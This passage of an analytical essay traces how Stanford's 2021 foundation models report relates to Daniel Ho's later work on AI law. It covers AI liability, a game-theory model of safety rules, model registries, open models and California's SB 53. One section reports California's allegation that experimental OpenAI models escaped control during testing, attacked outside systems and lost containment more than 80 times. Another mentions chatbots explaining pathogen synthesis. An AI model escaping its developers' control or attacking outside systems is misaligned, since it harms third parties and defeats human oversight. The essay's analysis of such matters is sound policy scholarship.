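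The report left out defamation and platform immunity. Platform immunity comes from Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. It is unclear whether the law covers text that a company's own model writes. Henderson, again without Ho, took up both topics in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), written with Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley. They argued that immunity depends partly on technical design, since a tool that quotes a web page is closer to a search engine than one that composes an accusation. They opposed blanket immunity but saw many obstacles to winning a case over harmful AI speech.

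One of those obstacles appeared in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim. Hallucinations were a prominent concern in the Law section, but the Legality section, by five of the same authors, surprisingly did not discuss whether people harmed by them could sue.

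### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that experimental models escaped OpenAI's control during testing in July and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI hosting platform Hugging Face.

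The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The first forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies. The second applies when someone unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares. The state argues that anyone who uses an internet-connected computer is at risk and should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's experiments.

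Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. The company also said it took the problem seriously and was cooperating with the attorney general, whereas the state accuses it of withholding details of other incidents. Even if all labs have the same problem, that doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care, and it could be a reason to sue more of them. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

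The nuisance claim may be harder to predict. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii describes an earlier attempt to use the same theory to pause OpenAI's products until it improved its safety measures. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. California's claim is closer to a traditional nuisance case, such as one against a factory polluting a river, because it concerns OpenAI's own activity rather than a product it sold. But the state will probably need to show a continuing danger to the public, because an attack on one company would not be enough. This may be why the state emphasizes in its complaint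 that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

RegLab announced on 17 November that Ho had commented on what the suit means for AI safety and regulation. The announcement does not describe his position.

The Legality section anticipated this case only in part. It said that developers could be legally responsible for harm and that courts would need standards for judging the risks of foundation models. But all its examples involve models in use, in a car, a hiring process or a government agency. California's complaint is about models that OpenAI had not released, so there was no deployer to share the blame, and the alleged victims had not chosen to use the models. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models and deliberately leaves them off during experiments.

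The suit also complicates the report's remark that legal remedies often come after the harm. California wants penalties for what has already happened, but it also wants an order that would change how OpenAI tests its next models.

### Should the duties fall on developers or deployers?

Legislatures can divide responsibility between developers and deployers in advance, rather than leaving courts to do it case by case. Ho and three Stanford colleagues described the basic dilemma in July 2026. Developers have more power to change the data and the model, but deployers know more about the risks of a particular use. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to study the effects of applying rules to one group or both. A later version appeared in the 2026 journal issue that Ho helped edit.

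In the simplest version of their model, a developer first chooses how much to invest in safety. A deployer then adapts the product and can add more safety but not remove any. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. If the developer brings safety to *b₀* and the deployer raises it to *b₁*, their profits are:

- developer: *δrb₁ − c₀b₀²*
- deployer: *(1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²*

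Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *δ* is the developer's share of that revenue, and *c₀* and *c₁* set the costs. Because the costs are quadratic, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the finished product or both. Either company can walk away if it would lose money, in which case neither earns anything.

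The equations give the following results when *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally:

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
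| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row shows the backfiring effect. The rule requires slightly less safety than the companies would have provided anyway. Because the developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.49, it stops investing. The deployer does all the work for almost no profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak rule backfires however the two companies share the revenue. They also prove that a rule on deployers can't backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have chosen without it.

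In the last row, regulating both companies doubles the product's safety and raises each company's profit by a third. The companies could have agreed to this without regulation, but the deployer moves last and would gain by investing less than it promised. Regulation makes that promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may explain why some AI companies ask to be regulated.

Ho and the other editors overgeneralize the result in one passage, where they write that developers will invest less in safety if rules target only deployers. The third row is a counterexample. Under a strict rule, the developer invests more than it would with no rule, because otherwise the deployer would withdraw. But the strict rule leaves the deployer with no profit.

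The model makes the strong assumptions that regulators can measure safety as a single number, that everyone obeys the rules or leaves the market, and that each company can predict what the others will do. The simplest version also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which is doubtful when the harm falls on people other than the customer. Laufer and colleagues relax this last assumption in a second version, where companies also invest in performance. In one example with three deployers, a rule that applied only to deployers made two of the three products less safe. These results show that safety rules can backfire under a range of conditions, but they don't measure how often real laws do.

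The model also doesn't cover what California alleges. It includes only the safety of a finished product, so in its equations a developer would lose nothing if its experiments harmed outsiders before there was anything to sell. Rules on both developers and deployers could still fail to cover that harm if they applied only to released models.

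## How far did the report shape Stanford's later work on AI governance?

Ho has worked on AI policy almost continuously since 2021, often with people who also wrote "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models". These collaborations may reflect shared interests rather than the report's influence, and some of Ho's projects began before the report existed. The best evidence of influence would be later work that cites the report as its starting point, but such work is hard to find.

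Bommasani and colleagues explain that the informal group behind the report also led to the founding of CRFM. Because the report and CRFM came from the same people at about the same time, CRFM's research can't count as an effect of the report without further evidence. The best candidate for such an effect is CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index, launched in 2023, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The report had encouraged universities to audit foundation models and publish what they found, and the index, which Ho did not co-author, comes close to that.

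### The National Research Cloud came first

In 2020 HAI proposed a National Research Cloud to give academic researchers affordable computing power and access to government data. Congress created a task force to plan it in January 2021, two months before the group behind the report formed, so the proposal may have influenced the report, but not the other way around. Bommasani and colleagues worried that universities could no longer afford to train the largest models. They wanted public investment like that in the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, and called the "nascent" cloud initiative a step in that direction.

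Ho, Jennifer King and others published a blueprint for the cloud in October 2021. They recommended that the government pay for time on commercial clouds at first while it tested its own public facilities. In January 2023 the task force delivered its plan for the cloud, by then called the National AI Research Resource, and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later and in 2025 invited proposals to run a permanent operations centre. Bills to write the resource into law, first introduced in 2023, had not passed by the end of 2025.

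According to Stanford HAI, Ho testified to the California Senate in February 2024 and recommended wider access to computing and data, more technical staff in government, and better information about AI risks. In December 2025, Ho and seven colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the 2021 report, asked the federal government to support "team science" that uses AI. These proposals agree with the report, but HAI would probably have made them without it.

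### What the ethics section recommended

The report's most concrete advice on governance is in the ethics section, which Ho did not sign. Kathleen Creel and eight co-authors noted that a deployer who found a bias in an adapted model had no automatic way to tell the developer. If several deployers found similar problems, the fault might lie in the foundation model itself, but nobody would notice unless someone collected the reports. Creel and the others wanted developers to set up public reporting channels, like the lists of known problems that open-source projects keep on GitHub. They also wanted each adapted product to carry a label naming the model and data behind it, so that people it harmed could trace the problem.

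Creel and the others wanted outsiders to audit models during a staged release. OpenAI had released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full model eight months later. They pointed out that a developer that chooses its own testers can pick friendly ones, and that testers may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. They suggested that a neutral board or federal auditors should decide who gets access. For high-stakes uses, they wanted legal standards that would require proof that an adapted model had certain properties.

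Even so, Creel and the others favoured releasing models. They reasoned that withholding a model would not stop a government or large organization capable of a major disinformation or hacking campaign, because it could probably build its own. They expected release to mainly help people with fewer resources, such as spammers and students who wanted to cheat, and thought the benefits of wider testing and use outweighed that harm.

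### Can regulators make these ideas work?

Ho took up several of the same subjects in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article he wrote with ten co-authors, three of whom had worked on the 2021 report. The article examines four popular proposals: making companies disclose information about their AI, and registering, licensing or auditing it.

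The title borrows a term from AI safety, where an aligned system pursues the goals people want it to. Guha and colleagues argue that regulation can go wrong in a similar way. A rule may do little about the harm that prompted it, or it may serve one goal at the expense of another. For example, regulators may want companies to check their models for racial bias and to hold less personal data, but checking for bias usually requires data about race.

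Guha and colleagues' main example of a poorly aimed rule concerns bioweapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four possible pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. The exercise added to calls for licences and restrictions on large models. Guha and colleagues found similar information on Wikipedia and argued that closer checks on laboratories might do more good. Their comparison is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026, but checks on laboratories would still help, whatever tool someone used to design the pathogen.

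They also ask whether the government could carry out each proposal. Disclosure rules may require things that nobody can reliably provide, such as a watermark in AI-written text. In a short version of the argument, Stanford HAI (2023) warned that licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear criteria and standards for testing models before release, all of which could take years. Licensing could also leave the market to a few rich companies. No federal agency was equipped to run audits, and private auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them.

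Guha and colleagues still see promise in outside audits if someone supervises the auditors. They suggest pooling the fees companies pay, limiting what else auditors can sell them, and setting up an oversight body like the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies. The ethics section had raised the same worry about independence, but because auditors could lose access to a model rather than because of who paid them.

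Their first recommendation is adverse event reporting, a system for collecting reports of failures and harms after a product is in use. US agencies already run such systems for drugs, aviation and workplace safety. With these reports, the government could learn about new risks as they appeared, without first deciding which models were dangerous. Guha and colleagues opposed a single new agency for AI, partly because at least eight agencies already had some authority over it.

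Adverse event reporting looks a lot like the reporting channels of 2021, but Creel and the others mainly wanted reports to reach developers, whereas Guha and colleagues want them to reach the government. Guha and colleagues take their precedents from existing federal systems. They cite the 2021 report for the technical point that models can perform much worse in conditions unlike those in their training data. Four of them had helped write that report, so the citation isn't evidence that it gave them the idea for adverse event reporting.

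### Should the government register frontier models?

Guha and colleagues had many doubts about registration. Gillian Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), published in the journal issue that Ho helped edit, argues for it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Ho's co-author on the 2020 study of federal agencies, proposed a national registry with Hadfield and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. He then co-wrote the article by Guha and colleagues, which uses that proposal as one of its examples.

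Hadfield starts from the idea that a government can't regulate models it knows nothing about. Before deploying one of the most advanced models, developers would have to register it by telling the government, in confidence, its size, what data and computing power went into it, how they had tested it, and what risks they knew of. The model would not have to pass any test. Businesses that bought access would have to check that the model was registered, much as employers check that new staff are allowed to work. If a model proved dangerous, the government could suspend its registration, and customers would have to stop using it.

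Guha and colleagues had objected that registration rules may pick out the wrong models. A threshold based on size misses smaller models that catch up with larger ones, and a threshold based on dangerous capabilities needs measurements that researchers have not agreed on. A model can also gain abilities after release, when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to other software. Companies may design around a threshold, as Nvidia did when it made slower chips to get past US export limits. Enforcement may also be weak. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55% broke federal rules on reporting results, even though the penalties can run to thousands of dollars a day.

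Hadfield's plan addresses some of these problems. The threshold is meant to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, so it does not have to match a model's danger exactly. A registry of only the most advanced models would avoid the amount of paperwork that worried Guha and colleagues, who counted more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face. Buyers would also do some of the enforcement, but they could confirm only that a developer had registered. The government would still have to check whether the developer told the truth. The power to suspend a model also makes the registry more like a licensing system, with the same risk to smaller competitors. Because the registry covers only models that a developer wants to deploy, it would miss the experimental ones in California's suit against OpenAI.

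The case for registering agents, AI systems that plan and act with little supervision, is stronger. If an agent signs a contract or breaks the law, the other side needs to know whom to sue. Companies deal with this by registering a name and an address for legal papers, and Hadfield wants a similar public record for agents, which could link each one to a responsible person or business. If the law one day let agents own property and be sued themselves, the record would list their identity and assets instead. Hadfield was unsure in 2025 whether agents would prove practical, but they are now in wide use. Most objections about measuring danger matter less here, because the main aim is to identify who is responsible.

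Hadfield also proposes "regulatory markets", an idea developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set a goal, such as a maximum rate of hallucinations, and license private firms to work out how AI companies should meet it. Each AI company would have to sign up with one. The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient firm. Hadfield replies that a firm whose clients missed the goal would lose its licence and all its business. That threat works only if the government can measure the result, and Guha and colleagues show that there is often no agreed way to do so.

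Federal policy does much less than either plan proposed. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for leading labs to share models with federal evaluators. The order explicitly rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing.

### Open models and marginal risk

The report's influence is easier to argue for in Ho's work on open foundation models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and change it. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), Ho and nine others argue that policymakers should look at marginal risk, which is the risk that an open model adds beyond closed models or existing technology such as search engines.

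The ethics section had used similar reasoning to discount harm by groups that could build their own models, though without the term or the comparison with search engines. Rishi Bommasani signed both documents, so the report may well have influenced this part of Ho's later work.

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues apply the test to several kinds of misuse. For disinformation, they think reaching an audience is the hard part, so rules for online platforms would do more than limits on models. For scam emails, the main danger is the malware that comes with the message, and closed models can write the message too. They found stronger evidence of harm from open image models, which people had used to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. But those models take little computing power to train, so a licensing rule for the most expensive models would not cover them.

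They also warn that a rule applying equally to all developers can still hurt open ones more. If the law makes developers liable for whatever people do with their models, a company with a closed model can block users or add safeguards, but one that has published its weights can't control what others do with them. Ho and co-authors developed this concern about policy proposals in *Science* in October 2024.

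The method has held up better than some of the 2023 findings. The group expected AI to help defenders as well as attackers in cybersecurity, and compared models with tools that already existed. A search engine can't break into a computer by itself, but California alleges that OpenAI's experimental models attacked outside systems. Those models were not open, but this makes comparing open models with closed ones more important, because a developer can switch off a model it runs itself, while nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

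### From incident reports to California law

In June 2025 Ho returned to adverse event reporting in a policy brief with Lindsey Gailmard and Drew Spence. According to Stanford HAI, the brief assesses the benefits of such systems and recommends how to build them. In its subtitle, Ho and his co-authors call them "the information infrastructure government needs to learn and act". Gailmard had also co-written the 2024 article, so the brief clearly grew out of it. Neither Gailmard nor Spence worked on the 2021 report.

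The same month, a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had set up published a report on frontier AI policy for California. RegLab says that Ho and other members of its team contributed. The group's three leaders were Cuéllar, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li, another author of the 2021 report. The California report recommended more transparency from developers, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and adverse event reporting. These recommendations are close to both the proposals in the ethics section and those of Guha and colleagues.

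Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Newsom's office called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report", and legislators credited the working group in the law's opening findings. The timing supports this, since the bill began with whistleblower protection and a plan for public computing, and its sponsor added the transparency and incident rules after the working group had published its report.

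That is good evidence that the working group influenced the law. It is much weaker evidence of influence by Ho, who was one of many contributors, and weaker still of influence by the 2021 report. The law also leaves out much of what the ethics section called for. It does not require outside audits, and it defines critical incidents narrowly, around deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A bias that recurred across products, the kind of problem Creel and the others had in mind, would usually not count.

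### AI inside government

Much of Ho's recent work is about how government itself uses AI. RegLab built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to find "policy sludge", outdated requirements that slow government down. STARA searches a whole body of law for every provision of a given kind. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, has worked with RegLab to find and delete old sections of the city's code, and New York, California and Maryland have begun similar projects.

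RegLab has also worked with Colorado's labour department to build and evaluate an AI tool for unemployment claims. In October 2026 it won support to work with Colorado and Maryland to develop and test a tool for making unemployment insurance enrolment easier. RegLab promises careful testing in its announcements but gives no measured results for the Colorado work, so it is too early to say whether claimants get faster or fairer decisions.

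The Colorado project fits well with the Law section's prediction that models would help agencies decide individual claims. The section did not predict that governments would use models to cut back their own laws. In both cases, though, Ho's earlier research, including the 2020 case study on disability benefits, is a more likely source than the report.

The same is true of evaluation. In November 2026 Ho, Danielle Sutton and Vera Lummis published a blueprint for how agencies can test AI in high-stakes public services. Creel and the others had warned in 2021 that agencies might adopt models carelessly because they lacked the expertise to understand them. But Ho and his co-authors had already proposed in the 2020 study that agencies check such tools against human decisions. RegLab now also evaluates AI for others. California has chosen it as the independent evaluator of AskCA, an AI assistant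 that helps people find state and local services.

### Which questions of 2021 are still open?

In July 2026 Ho and three Stanford colleagues introduced eight papers on law and AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They divided the papers into those about how law can govern AI and those about how AI can help people understand and apply law. The report's Legality and Law sections had split the subject in much the same way five years earlier.

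Several of the questions are the same as in the report, too. Pamela Samuelson starts from the dispute over whether developers may train on copyrighted work and asks whether collective licences could pay the authors. She finds that the cost of arranging so many payments would be a serious obstacle. Other contributors return to what discrimination law allows developers to do about race, and to how responsibility should be divided between developers and deployers. In the introduction, Ho and the other editors still describe access to justice as one of the greatest hopes for AI, and they note that the United States ranks 112th of 143 countries for how accessible and affordable its civil justice is.

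Some of the questions have changed. In 2021 a question in the Law section was whether a model could apply a legal rule at all. The editors now ask how to train a model when lawyers disagree about what the law is, and how to judge the work of a lawyer and an AI together. One of the papers uses AI to find ambiguous rules and rewrite them so that readers interpret them more consistently. The editors note that consistency alone is not enough, since everyone could agree on a bad reading. They say less about two questions from the Legality section: whether the First Amendment protects a model's output, and who owns that output.

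The people overlap even more than the questions do. Three of the four editors, Ho, Julian Nyarko and Christopher Manning, wrote parts of the 2021 report, and its acknowledgments thank the fourth, Vanessa Parli, for helping to organize it. The editors use the term "foundation model," but the introduction's twenty references do not include the report, which introduced the term.
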